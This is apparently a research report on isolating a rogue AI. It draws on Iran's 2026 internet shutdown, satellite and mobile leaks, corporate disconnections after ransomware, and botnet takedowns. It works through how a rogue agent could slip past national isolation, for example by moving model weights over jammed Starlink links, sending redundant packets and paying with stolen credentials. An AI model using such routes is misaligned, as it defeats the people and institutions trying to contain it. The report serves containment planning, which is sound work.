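*Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) reports that during Iran's wartime shutdown, traffic from approved users and organizations amounted to less than 1 percent of the country's normal level. Most of the population was offline, but the remaining connections could still carry a lot of data. At the height of the January shutdown, a government adviser gave high-quality video interviews to foreign broadcasters. A connection that carries live video can also carry a model's weights, though more slowly than a data center's connection would.

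Some Iranian services stayed reachable because their traffic, like ArvanCloud's, hardly ever passed through the gateways. Counts by Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka suggest how common this was. In the networks they classified, about 7,150 machines were visible from abroad on at least 12 of the 14 days they counted between March 22 and April 6. About 1,650 of these, or 23 percent, were in networks reached almost entirely through other countries, so better filtering at the border would not have affected them.

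Exemptions also grew with time. In *Iran's Internet Blackout*, Madory (2026) found that after about seven weeks the allowed traffic was orders of magnitude larger than during the first ten days of the January shutdown. He suggests that exemptions can relieve the pressure on a government to end a shutdown. If removing a rogue AI took months, businesses would probably make the same demands for exemptions, and the isolation would become less complete before the AI was removed.

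Traffic fell on March 15, reportedly during a government crackdown on approved users who were sharing their access. Such users know they are sharing it, but a user may not know that an AI agent has taken over their computer.

Some openings seem to have been accidental. On March 12, internet service returned for 40 minutes while a major fixed-line operator's routes were unstable, and Madory thinks the instability may have removed the block. In that time, a server with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could receive 300 gigabytes. On January 9, Iranian universities, which are among the likelier places to have GPUs that can run a large model, regained access for several hours through IPM, the smaller of the two gateways.

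Private lines are easy to overlook. Banks and multinational companies lease international circuits that may bypass the filters used for public traffic, and China permits such circuits for companies' internal use. A government that wants to close them needs a current list from the carriers. It may also leave some open so that payments can continue.

Mobile phones create two further gaps. Near a border, a phone with a foreign SIM card may connect to a tower in the neighboring country, since signals can travel tens of kilometers over open ground. Even far from the border, a visitor's phone can roam on a local network. The local operator usually sends the phone's data to the visitor's home network before it enters the internet, so any exemption for roaming opens a path abroad. In October 2025, Russia began blocking mobile data on foreign SIM cards for the first 24 hours after they connect to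 a Russian network, again citing drones.

### Satellites: 50,000 terminals and one operator

Satellite internet bypasses a country's gateways. A terminal, usually a small dish, exchanges radio signals with a satellite, which relays the data to a ground station that can be in another country. SpaceX's Starlink is the most widely used service. Aceto and colleagues cite an estimate that activists and others had smuggled about 50,000 Starlink terminals into Iran since 2022. That is one for every 1,800 people, far too few to replace the normal internet, but many terminals served more than one household because their owners used homemade VPNs to share the connections over the domestic network with people they trusted. A program on that network that obtained the password for one of these VPNs could reach the rest of the world without being near a dish.

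Iran tried to stop Starlink terminals with threats and radio interference. Owning one can bring six months to two years in prison, and importing more than ten can bring up to ten years, according to Euronews (2026). Madory mentions a newer law that treats using Starlink as espionage, which carries the death penalty. Such penalties may deter a person from switching on a dish, but they wouldn't deter an AI agent from using one that is already running.

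A Starlink terminal needs to know its own location to find the satellites, and it normally uses GPS for this. Supercluster, a space news site, quotes an analyst who thinks Iran probably disrupted Starlink by jamming GPS signals. Euronews reports packet losses of up to 40 percent in parts of Tehran, while Aceto and colleagues report up to 80 percent in some areas for some of the time. According to Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* (2026), the 80 percent figure comes from anonymous users whose reports one Iranian expert passed on.

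Firmer evidence supports a lower figure, but it comes from a single terminal. bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026) reports that the terminal's diagnostic data showed false GPS signals and a steady 20 percent loss over 24 minutes. Some connections elsewhere in the country had no trouble. Jamming works only within range of the jammer, and it also disrupts other systems that depend on satellite navigation. The Space Review reports that interference affected 1,100 vessels near the Strait of Hormuz between February 28 and April 30.

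SpaceX, which operates Starlink, can cut off terminals far more precisely than a jammer can. It has to know roughly where each terminal is to serve it, and every terminal has an account, so the company can block an area or a single dish. In October 2025, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centers in Myanmar. Reuters reported the same year that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had ordered Starlink coverage shut off in part of Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022.

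A government without authority over the operator has much less power. Iran asked the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, to have Starlink disabled on its territory. In November 2025, the agency's Radio Regulations Board strongly urged Norway, which along with the United States is responsible for Starlink's registration, to have the operator disable the service in Iran. Starlink continued to work there because the board cannot enforce its decisions.

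SpaceX would probably be more willing to help in an AI emergency, since it would not be helping to silence protesters. The United States could also pressure it directly. Satellite links might then be easier to close than Iran's experience suggests, at least if everyone agreed on which area to isolate. But responders may be relying on satellite terminals after a network shutdown, and a blanket cutoff could disconnect them, so the company would need a list of terminals to leave connected.

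Newer Starlink satellites can also connect directly to ordinary mobile phones, without a dish that could be found or confiscated. Aceto and colleagues found no reports that anyone had used this service in Iran during the January shutdown. If it becomes common, a country could have millions of possible links instead of tens of thousands, though each would be slow.

People also turned to apps that pass messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth, without an internet connection. One Iranian app had more than 72,000 downloads in the first three days of the January shutdown. Bluetooth's short range and low speed make these apps suitable for text but impractical for large files.

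### What one satellite link is worth to software

A rogue AI moving a 500-gigabyte model into an isolated country through one satellite terminal would need about 11 hours at 100 megabits per second, a plausible download speed. Sending the same file out would take longer because terminals upload at perhaps 10 megabits per second. The one-megabit connection in the table represents a weak link, such as a direct-to-phone service.

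Jamming lengthens these times. Ordinary file-transfer software slows down sharply when packets are lost, because it treats losses as a sign of congestion. Software written for bad connections can keep sending at full speed and add spare packets from which the receiver reconstructs the missing ones. If a fraction p of packets is lost, this software has to send about 1/(1 − p) times as many, which is 1.25 times as many at 20 percent loss and five times as many at 80 percent.

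| Speed | No loss | 20% loss | 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 11 hours | 14 hours | 2.3 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 4.6 days | 5.8 days | 23 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 46 days | 58 days | 7.6 months |

These are best cases for the AI, since they assume the link never drops out completely and nobody else uses it. Even so, heavy jamming slows the transfer of a large model but does not make it impossible. An AI with access to several terminals could send a different part of the file through each and reassemble it inside the country. Once one complete copy had arrived, further copies could travel over the domestic network at normal speed.

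A four-kilobyte command fits into three packets and takes about three thousandths of a second to send at 10 megabits per second. If the AI sent each packet 20 times, which would take less than a tenth of a second in total, there would be a 97 percent chance of all three getting through even if 80 percent of packets were lost. Jamming that ruins a video call therefore does almost nothing to stop copies of an AI from coordinating, provided they can wait for moments when the link works.

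Money would not be much of an obstacle either for an agent with stolen payment credentials. Black-market data in Tehran cost as much as $7.50 per gigabyte at times, about 100 times the normal price, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026). Many Iranian families could not afford to stay online. At $7.50 per gigabyte, 500 gigabytes would cost $3,750.

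Isolation is therefore most useful before a capable model has entered the country, while the AI still has a large file to move.

### A faster shutdown and a ready-made censor

Preparation lets a country disconnect sooner and stay isolated longer. Domestic services helped Iran continue its wartime shutdown for almost three months. An unprepared country might have to reconnect after a few days because its shops could not take payments, even if nobody had removed the AI.

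The same preparation makes it easier to cut people off for political reasons. Madory has argued that domestic networks and nightly mobile shutdowns make a shutdown less damaging to the government that orders it, and so make further shutdowns more likely. Iran's record fits this. In early March a government spokesperson said that access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further". The police texted threats to users who kept trying to reach the global internet. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, gave Iran 9 points out of 100 for internet freedom in its 2026 report, according to VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* (2026).

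The exemptions to the wartime shutdown undermined its official justification, which was security. A Tehran sociologist quoted by Madory pointed out that military officials and diplomats kept full access although they were more likely targets of cyberattacks. A government fighting a rogue AI would have to check its most valuable connections first instead of exempting them. Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, later called the shutdowns a failure that had done more economic harm than good, and said VPNs had defeated the controls, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Iranischer Vizepräsident erklärt Internetsperren für gescheitert*. Aref is a reformist, and reformists had reasons to criticize the policy, but his claim about VPNs is consistent with the leaks researchers measured.

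Ending a shutdown can also be difficult when powerful institutions want it to continue. Iran's president ordered internet access restored in May, but the Revolutionary Guards opposed the order and an administrative court halted it, according to VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country* (2026). Access did return, but on the first full day connectivity was at about 86 percent of its earlier level and traffic at about 40 percent. The government has since confirmed that agencies sometimes deliberately slow the internet.

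Countries that worry about this could build the domestic services without the central filter. Local DNS, exchange points, payment systems and stores of software updates would keep a country running after an earthquake or a cable failure as well as during an AI emergency, without giving officials a way to block websites. Disconnecting would be slower, because the government would still have to ask each operator to close its foreign links.

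## Case reports: organizations that disconnected themselves

A company can cut itself off more easily than a country can, because it owns its network and needs no new law. Several large organizations have disconnected during an attack and later explained their decisions to investigators or legislators. Their attackers were people, mostly criminals using ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the criminals can demand payment for the key. But an organization that found a rogue AI in its network would face the same choice, either to disconnect at once and stop much of its own work or to wait and learn more.

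In the table, a dash marks missing information.

| Organization | Who decided | Time from detection to disconnection | What stopped | Effect on the attack | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, June 2017 | — | — | Multiple systems | Too late for the container businesses | About a week for the first important applications |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Control center supervisor | About 70 minutes | 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline | No known spread to the pipeline's controls | 5 days until restart |
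| Ireland's health service, May 2021 | Network and infrastructure specialists | 2 hours 20 minutes from first report to decision | All IT systems and the internet connection | Removed the attackers' access after encryption had begun | 130 days |
| Co-op, April 2025 | Technology staff | Minutes for one account, 2 days for remote access, about a week for one network zone | Remote work, then back-office systems | Prevented encryption but not data theft | About 2 weeks |
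| Marks & Spencer, April 2025 | The company | 6 days for online orders | Online shopping and many internal systems | More than half of systems unaffected | Nearly 7 weeks for online shopping, months for other systems |
| Jaguar Land Rover, September 2025 | The company | — | Vehicle production | — | About 5 weeks until a phased restart |

### Disconnecting after the damage had begun

On June 27, 2017, a worm called NotPetya reached a computer in the Odessa office of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, through Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread across the company's whole network, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*. Maersk shut down multiple systems to stop it, but Deloitte, which helped with the recovery, writes that the malware still destroyed all of Maersk's Windows computer capability. Maersk's chair later said the company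 had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers (Paganini, *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*, 2018).

In its quarterly report, quoted in Digital Stats' *A malware attack cost a shipping company up to $300m* (2017), Maersk said the malware affected only its container-related businesses and that six of the group's nine businesses kept operating normally. Maersk credited containment, but separate networks may have protected those six businesses as much as the shutdown did. The attack still cost the company $250 million to $300 million, according to *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017).

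Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), faced a slower attack and still disconnected late. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, the attackers started their ransomware at about 01:00 on May 14, 2021. Hospitals began reporting failures at 02:50, and at 04:36 staff found encrypted servers in the HSE's data center. On a call at 05:10, network and infrastructure specialists decided to cut all of the health network's internal and external connections. The chief executive told the board about the attack at around 06:00.

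The decision removed the attackers' access, but it is hard to tell how much damage it prevented. HSE managers estimated that the ransomware encrypted 80 percent of the IT environment. Investigators confirmed encryption on about 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations, out of more than 70,000 devices. PwC considers this count a minimum because staff had rebuilt some machines before anyone examined them. If the true number was closer to the investigators' count, most devices escaped encryption, though some may have escaped because they were switched off at one in the morning rather than because of the disconnection.

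The shutdown also stopped systems that the ransomware hadn't reached. That morning, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. Some cancer patients could not safely continue radiotherapy because their treatment plans were inaccessible. Even so, PwC calls the shutdown the most pragmatic option, because the network was "flat", with few internal barriers, and the HSE had no rehearsed way to isolate only part of it.

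Much smaller measures had worked a day or two earlier. On May 12, one hospital investigated its own alerts, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings. The next day, Ireland's Department of Health installed new security software after a warning from its supplier. The hospital escaped encryption, and so did the vast majority of the department's systems. The hospital had also warned the HSE, whose staff wrongly concluded that the hospital was attacking them. PwC thinks the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded as these two organizations did.

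### Stopping production as a precaution

Colonial Pipeline shut down equipment that, as far as anyone knows, the attackers had not reached. Its 5,500-mile pipeline supplies fuel to the eastern United States. Joseph Blount, its chief executive, testified to Congress that an employee found a ransom note on an office computer just before 05:00 on May 7, 2021. The employee told the control center's operations supervisor, who ordered a shutdown of the whole pipeline. Staff began at about 05:55 and confirmed by 06:10 that every line had closed.

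The order was meant to keep the malware out of the separate network that controls the pipeline, if it wasn't there already. Nobody can know whether the malware would have spread to that network, so the shutdown may have prevented a much worse accident or nothing. Blount told senators he had feared far worse consequences given how little the company knew (Fortune, 2021). The shutdown affected 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel supply and led to shortages at filling stations, according to Transport Topics' *Colonial Pipeline CEO Defends Cyberattack Response*. The company restarted the pipeline on May 12.

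Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, also chose to shut down its systems after a cyberattack at the start of September 2025. Its factories did not begin a phased restart until October 8. The company reported £196 million in exceptional costs from the attack for the quarter ending in September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the country lost £1.9 billion and that the stoppage affected more than 5,000 organizations. Many were suppliers and dealers whose own computers still worked, but whose orders stopped because of a shutdown they had no say in.

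### Co-op and Marks & Spencer

In April 2025, attackers impersonated staff to get into the systems of two British retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op. M&S executives described their company's response to members of Parliament in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), and Co-op executives testified after them.

The attackers got into M&S on April 17, just before the Easter weekend. The company noticed them late on the afternoon of April 19 and held its first crisis meeting at 10 p.m. It shut down some systems to protect them, and on April 25 it stopped taking online orders. The suspension lasted nearly seven weeks, according to Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025). M&S estimated that the attack would reduce its profit by £300 million before insurance payments, with each week offline costing about £10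 million.

The Co-op detected its attackers much sooner. Rob Elsey, its chief digital information officer, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers began misusing an employee's account on April 25, about an hour after obtaining it. Security software restricted the account and alerted staff within minutes. Staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking more accounts. On April 27 they restricted remote access, which prevented some employees from working from home.

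These steps slowed the attackers but did not remove them. On May 1, the Co-op found software inside its network trying to contact the attackers' website, probably to fetch the ransomware. The company blocked the known addresses, but machines in that part of the network were contacting 4,000 websites a minute, and one unlisted address might have been enough to fetch it. Staff therefore paused all communication in that part of the network. They kept the pause in place for about a week while they rebuilt around 40 important machines, and restored service after about 14 days.

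The Co-op's shops, payments and online business kept running because they were on separate parts of the network. Its warehouses went back to manual processes, and its legal services business stopped taking new clients. The attackers still copied members' names, addresses and dates of birth.

Both companies made their most disruptive cuts about six or seven days after detection, so the main difference was how long the attackers worked unseen, which was two days at M&S and about an hour at the Co-op. But earlier detection may not explain the whole gap in recovery times. M&S had older, more interconnected systems and sold a third of its clothing and home goods online, so the same cut would have cost it more. Rehearsal does not distinguish the two companies, because both had practiced for a cyberattack. Elsey said that practicing this exact scenario had helped, whereas M&S chairman Archie Norman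 said the simulations were nothing like the real event.

### What allowed people to act quickly

Staff made the fastest decisions without waiting for the board. Colonial's supervisor could stop the pipeline on his own, and the HSE's specialists made their decision 29 minutes after the HSE declared a critical incident. At the Co-op, software acted before any person did, though only against one account. Dominic Kendal-Ward, the Co-op's general counsel, said the most useful part of its preparation was settling how people would make decisions under pressure, because nobody can predict which system will fail.

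Authority to disconnect is of little use if nobody recognizes the emergency. On May 7, a week before the encryption, the HSE's antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike, a tool commonly used by ransomware groups, on six servers. HSE staff learned of the alerts only when a supplier pointed them out on May 12 and 13. The HSE had an outside emergency response team under contract, but instead of calling that team, its security staff asked colleagues to restart the servers.

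People also need to know how their systems are connected. Norman advised other companies to keep a rigorous map of how their systems interact, what each server hosts and who has access. The HSE had no offline copies of its network diagrams and no complete list of its applications, so staff had to compile a list during the emergency. The Co-op could isolate one zone because it had already divided its network. Ireland's COVID-19 vaccination system was hosted separately in the cloud and was offline for only a few hours.

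The order in which an organization restarts its systems determines how long it stays disconnected. Some systems, such as the directory that checks users' passwords, have to return first because others depend on them. The HSE recovered its main directory within days but had no agreed list of clinical priorities for restoring the rest. It did not publish its rules for safely reconnecting computers until May 24, ten days after the shutdown. At least one possibly infected system went back online before investigators had cleared it.

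The attackers released a decryption key after six days, but the HSE still needed a month to decrypt 47 percent of its servers and three months to decrypt them all. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, compares the HSE's 130-day recovery with an average of 70 days. The HSE detected the attack in 57 days, against an average of 207, but only because the attackers revealed themselves by encrypting its files.

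Organizations can stay disconnected longer if they can work without computers. M&S's general counsel advised companies to make sure they can run on pen and paper. Elsey thinks relying on paper is no longer sustainable and wants a separate set of backup systems for essential services. Paper helped the HSE's less digital services, but handwritten laboratory requests take longer and are easier to get wrong.

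### Cutting off the responders

Disconnection can make an attack harder to fight. HSE staff lost email and networked phones on the first morning, partly because the ransomware had encrypted the mail servers. The HSE texted its staff's work phones at 14:00, seven hours after the national broadcaster reported the attack. It had no central list of staff contact details and no tested backup channel, so teams used several messaging services and had trouble reaching each other. Senior managers received clean mailboxes the next day, but the first clean laptops didn't arrive until May 19. Maersk's workers improvised with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017).

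Switching computers off may also keep responders from seeing what the attacker is doing. The HSE kept no central logs, and the ransomware had destroyed the server that collected its antivirus alerts. Investigators began installing their own monitoring software that afternoon, but it couldn't run on computers that were switched off. Switching a computer off also erases anything held only in its working memory, which can include traces of the attack.

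Disconnecting a computer while leaving it on preserves more evidence than shutting it down, but also lets any malicious program already on it keep running. That makes it a poor choice against ransomware that is still encrypting files. Against an AI agent, it would work well only if the model ran elsewhere, since a local copy could keep deleting files or altering records.

M&S accepted a slower recovery in return for more control. It initially banned all remote work on its systems, so everyone repairing them had to be inside a protected data center. This kept out intruders using stolen passwords, but it also kept out contractors around the world who could have helped remotely.

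### The cases nobody hears about

These are some of the worst known attacks, so they probably make disconnection look less effective than it is. A company that isolates three computers in time has little reason to announce it. The Irish hospital and Department of Health cases are known partly because the same attackers crippled the HSE. Even serious attacks can stay secret. Norman told MPs that M&S had reason to believe two large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them. Needless shutdowns after false alarms probably go unreported too, so the published cases cannot show how often disconnecting is the right decision.

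The quality of the accounts also varies. PwC examined more than 2,500 documents and other records and interviewed over 190 people, while the retailers and Colonial were publicly defending their own decisions. M&S, for example, stressed that it had chosen to take systems down, which reflects better on the company than losing them.

In most of these cases, one company owned the network and could order its own staff to disconnect it. The HSE's network was more like the internet because it also connected hospitals that were separate legal entities. The HSE could not require them to meet security standards, and nobody had settled which decisions belonged to the center and which to each hospital. After the central order to power down, one hospital hired an outside firm, which declared it unaffected, and the hospital resumed critical radiotherapy within the first week. PwC's review also lists that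 hospital among those with encrypted files, so either the firm missed something or the review is inconsistent.

The HSE did not tell the service that reimburses family doctors and pharmacists about the attack until 09:22, more than four hours after deciding to disconnect. That service then decided for itself to shut down. A worm that doubled every hour would have grown about eighteenfold during that delay.

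## Case reports: containment that leaves the internet running

Maersk, Colonial Pipeline and the HSE fought their attackers by switching off systems they needed themselves. Internet providers, domain registries, cloud companies and police can sometimes fight an attack by removing one thing it needs and leaving everything else connected, as they have done against worms and botnets for more than twenty years. This works only while the attack needs what they remove, so its value against a rogue AI campaign would depend on what the agents relied on and how fast they could replace it.

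### Filtering at the provider

To filter a worm, an engineer sets the provider's routers to block packets with a feature that all the worm's packets share. Slammer's packets all went to port 1434, so many sites could block them with little disruption, but they did so too late to limit the spread. A filter also can't stop machines on the same side of it from infecting each other.

A provider that knows an attacker's address can null-route it instead. This is quick to set up, but it also cuts off every other service at that address.

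A port filter can't easily single out AI agents, because they mostly use encrypted web connections on the same port as online shops and banks. Null routing could work against an agent that takes orders from one dedicated server. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents fetched their commands from a public dataset, so null routing would also have blocked other traffic to the site hosting it.

### Cutting off one hosting company

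A hosting company reaches the internet through other networks, and if all of them disconnect it, its customers' servers go offline together. McColo, a host in San Jose, California, had only two providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that McColo's customers included the controllers of six major botnets. The infected machines that sent the botnets' spam were elsewhere, but they needed instructions from McColo's servers.

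Spamhaus complains in *Another one bytes the dust* (2008) that it and others had warned about McColo for several years. *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo* (Claburn, 2008) reports that McColo's internet providers acted only after a Washington Post reporter had gathered evidence for four months and presented it to them. They disconnected McColo on November 11, 2008, and spam fell at once. Claburn reports a 60 percent drop, from an average of 30.1 messages a second the month before to 11.9. Spamhaus also measured about 60 percent. Other reports ranged from 5 to 90 percent, and Spamhaus thinks the low figures came from places that counted spam only after their filters had removed most of it.

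The infected machines could still receive commands, and they resumed sending spam when McColo got back online for a few hours through a reseller on November 15. Spam had fallen by 70 percent, according to Google's *2008* (2009), but by January it had grown by 156 percent from its November level, which would put it at about three-quarters of the old volume. It was fully back by the second half of March, according to Google (2009), so four months of preparation had reduced spam for about four months.

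Later disconnections had shorter effects. Spam recovered in under a month after the provider 3FN went offline and in two days after Real Host did, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). The spammers had presumably learned not to rely on one host. A rogue AI that ran on one company's servers would be as vulnerable as the McColo botnets were, but probably only to the first disconnection.

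### Taking over a domain

Malicious software often finds its controller by looking up a domain name. Defenders can register the name first, or ask the registry that manages it to block it or hand it over. Once they control the name, they can point it at a sinkhole, a server of their own. Infected machines then contact the sinkhole and receive no orders, and the defenders can record the machines' addresses and pass them on to the owners.

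WannaCry is the cheapest containment success on record. Marcus Hutchins stopped the worm by registering a domain for £8.50, a price given by TechCentral. His account, MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), dates the start of the outbreak to about 08:00 UTC on May 12, 2017. He began looking into it at about 13:30 UTC, ran a sample, and saw it contact the domain, which was then unregistered. Silicon UK's *How One Security Reseacher Stopped WannaCry Ransomware Attack* puts the registration at about 16:30 British time (15:30 UTC), so the worm had been spreading for at most seven and a half hours.

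Hutchins registered the domain to count infections and did not know that this would stop the worm. A colleague who read the code a few hours later mistakenly told him that the registration had set off the encryption. Hutchins tested this by running the worm twice. It did nothing when it could reach the domain and encrypted his files when it could not. He thinks the worm's author meant the domain check to detect researchers' test environments, some of which answer a lookup of any name.

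This halt depended on a working internet. A company that blocked the unfamiliar domain as a precaution, or a country that cut its foreign connections that evening, would have let the worm restart on machines that could no longer reach the sinkhole. MalwareTech also warned that the domain stopped only this version, and that the attackers could remove the check and try again.

A botnet operator can make domains harder to block by having the infected machines calculate new ones. Srizbi, one of the botnets that lost its control servers at McColo, did this as a fallback. The security firm FireEye worked out the names and bought them before the operators could, but after about two weeks it could no longer afford to. Some 100,000 infected machines could then reach new control servers in Estonia for about 13 hours before someone disconnected those too, according to The Register (2008).

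### Conficker: 250 domains a day, then 50,000

Conficker tested the same defense on a much larger scale. During the worm's first night in November 2008, SRI, a research institute, saw the number of infected computers probing its monitored addresses rise from 3,000 to 115,000 an hour. This implies that the number doubled about every three hours. Each infected computer generated a list of 250 domains a day and checked them for instructions. Researchers soon reproduced the lists and registered the domains, but buying 500 a day would have cost thousands of dollars daily, according to CircleID (2009).

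The defenders needed help from the registries, and on February 3, 2009, about ten weeks after the outbreak, they met in Atlanta to organize it. ICANN, the body that oversees the domain name system, waived its fees. By February 12 the new Conficker Working Group had registered every name the worm would generate over the next ten days. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes what happened next, based on interviews with 15 of the group's members.

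Conficker's author responded within four days with a version that could receive updates without contacting a particular domain. Another version, released in late February, generated 50,000 names a day under more than 100 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .in). Each computer tried only 500 of them, so the author could have reached about 1 percent of these computers a day through one overlooked name. The group had less than three weeks to recruit registries in over 100 countries before the computers started trying the new names on April 1.

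The group blocked all the names on April 1, and nothing happened. About a week later the author bypassed the blocks by sending an update directly between infected computers. The update installed one program that sent spam and another that sold fake antivirus software.

Mistakes also let some updates through. On March 10 and 17, the group failed to register two domains from the older lists. It had been handling 500 names a day since the Atlanta meeting, so it missed only roughly one in 10,000. But every computer with the older versions tried every name on its list. Nearly a million computers received the new version that spring, at least some of them because of these two mistakes.

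The members thought their greatest success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet. The author may not have tried very hard, as the review acknowledges, and the publicity may have been a deterrent. They thought their greatest failure was not cleaning up the infected computers. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), ICANN's account, cites an estimate that seven million were still infected in October 2009. The defenders could block the author's orders to Conficker, but they could not order it to delete itself because it accepted only files signed with the author's key.

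The members advised putting more effort into cleanup from the start, planning for a long fight and hiring two or three staff to support the volunteers. Piscitello concludes that blocking lists of names does not scale. Some national registries refused to block names without a court order, and even one day's delay matters when the list changes daily. Some names on the lists belonged to real businesses. Southwest Airlines had to redirect one of its domains before millions of infected computers tried to contact it on March 13.

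An AI agent that used a fixed domain or a predictable list of domains would be vulnerable in the same way. But the working group could prepare because researchers could read Conficker's future behavior in its code, and an agent that chooses its next step as it goes has no such list for them to find.

### Revoking credentials and suspending accounts

Credentials are a more promising target, because agents need them for almost everything they do on other people's systems. Responders first list the passwords, keys and tokens the agent may hold. The services that issued them must then invalidate each one and end any open sessions, since a service may accept a logged-in user for hours after a password change. Legitimate programs that used a revoked key stop working until they get a new one.

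The list of credentials and accounts to disable is usually the weak point. At Hugging Face, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Finding all of an attacker's accounts takes time. Anthropic spent about ten days investigating the 2025 espionage campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. Suspending a cloud account does more than revoking a password, because the cloud company can also stop the machines rented through that account.

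Certificates are harder to revoke because the computers that rely on them have to check whether they are still valid, and many don't check reliably. Attackers may also have a second certificate. In July 2010, the issuer revoked a stolen certificate that had made part of the Stuxnet worm look like legitimate software. The next day, researchers found a new Stuxnet file signed with another company's certificate.

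### Removing malicious software from other people's machines

If police control the servers that send orders to infected machines, they can do more than block those orders. In January 2021, after an investigation that reportedly lasted almost two years, police from eight countries took over several hundred servers belonging to Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malware. It had infected more than 1.6 million computers. The computers began contacting police servers instead, and German police used this connection to distribute a file that removed Emotet on April 25. But the people who knew how to build Emotet were still free, and the operators were back by November with help from another botnet.

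Owners seldom notice or update their home routers, so American authorities have repaired malware-infected ones remotely with a court's approval. In January 2024 they neutralized a network of hundreds of small office and home routers controlled by Russian military intelligence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* (2024). A similar operation in April 2026, called Masquerade, dealt with TP-Link routers that a Russian unit had been exploiting since at least 2024. The unit had changed the routers' DNS settings to send selected users to fake login pages.

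The FBI wrote commands that collected evidence from the routers, restored their DNS settings and blocked the original way in, and it tested the commands extensively on the affected models. *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* reports that the routers otherwise kept working normally. The operation covered routers in more than 23 US states but not those abroad. Owners can undo the changes with a factory reset, perhaps without realizing that this restores the old weakness.

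In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million routers, webcams and similar devices. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that American investigators seized servers and domains, which cuts off commands to the devices but leaves them infected. One of the four, Kimwolf, had already slowed somewhat after a security firm disclosed the flaw it used, but Krebs on Security (2026) reports that several other botnets then copied its method.

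Two later operations show that defenders can disrupt malware networks that have no central server. Glassworm, which infected software developers' computers, had four separate command channels, including a public calendar service. According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026), the security company and its partners disrupted all four at the same moment on May 26, because the operators could have used any surviving channel to rebuild the others.

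Machines infected with Sality passed orders to each other and checked every 40 minutes which of their contacts were still online. On August 31, when more than 15,000 machines were infected, CrowdStrike and its partners began replacing the real contacts on the machines' lists with sinkholes. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that this worked because Sality accepted any machine that answered correctly, and because its operator had no practical way to change the protocol. Malware already on the machines stays active until someone removes it. Both accounts come from the company that led the operations, and both are too recent to show whether the operators will return.

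### Long preparation, quick effect

The preparation times in the table are not strictly comparable, because some investigations began long after the attack did. A dash marks missing information.

| Operation | Dependency | Time beforehand | Time to take effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | One port | Less than an hour at many sites | At once, at each filter | Most vulnerable machines already infected |
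| McColo, 2008 | Servers at one host | 4 months of gathering evidence | Within hours | Spam back after 4 months |
| Conficker, 2009 | Predictable domains | 10 weeks from outbreak to joint plan | 9 days to get 10 days ahead | Millions of machines still infected |
| WannaCry, 2017 | One domain | At most 7.5 hours from outbreak | Seconds after the domain went live | Only this version stopped |
| Emotet, 2021 | Known control servers | About 2 years of investigation | Days to redirect, 3 months to remove | Back after 10 months |
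| Masquerade, 2026 | Known router flaws | About 2 years from first known misuse | — | US routers only |
| Glassworm, 2026 | Four known channels | More than a year from first known activity | At once | Infections remain |
| Sality, 2026 | Unchangeable protocol | 23 years from first sighting | Gradual, as machines check their contacts | Infections remain |

Most of the measures worked within hours once they began. The response to WannaCry was also quick to prepare, because Hutchins needed nobody's permission to buy a domain. The response to Conficker required companies and registries around the world to agree, and a worm that kept spreading at its initial speed would have run out of machines to infect long before they met.

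### What an AI agent could not easily replace

The case for targeted action is that a capable agent needs resources that a botnet doesn't. Unless it has its own copy of a model, it has to send queries to someone else's, and the company running that model can refuse them. If it has a copy of a large model, it needs powerful accelerators (GPUs and similar chips), most of which are in data centers whose owners know who is renting them. To rent more, it needs an account and a way to pay. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, all the extra credentials are linked to one firm's verified billing account, so the cloud company could trace them from that account.

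However, an agent can change accounts, payment methods and machines. Conficker's author responded to a worldwide defensive effort in four days, and software that writes its own code might need only minutes. Defenders who close one account at a time would then fall further behind with each round, as they did against spammers after McColo. Acting on everything at once, as in the Glassworm operation, gives the agent less chance to adapt, but only if the defenders have found everything.

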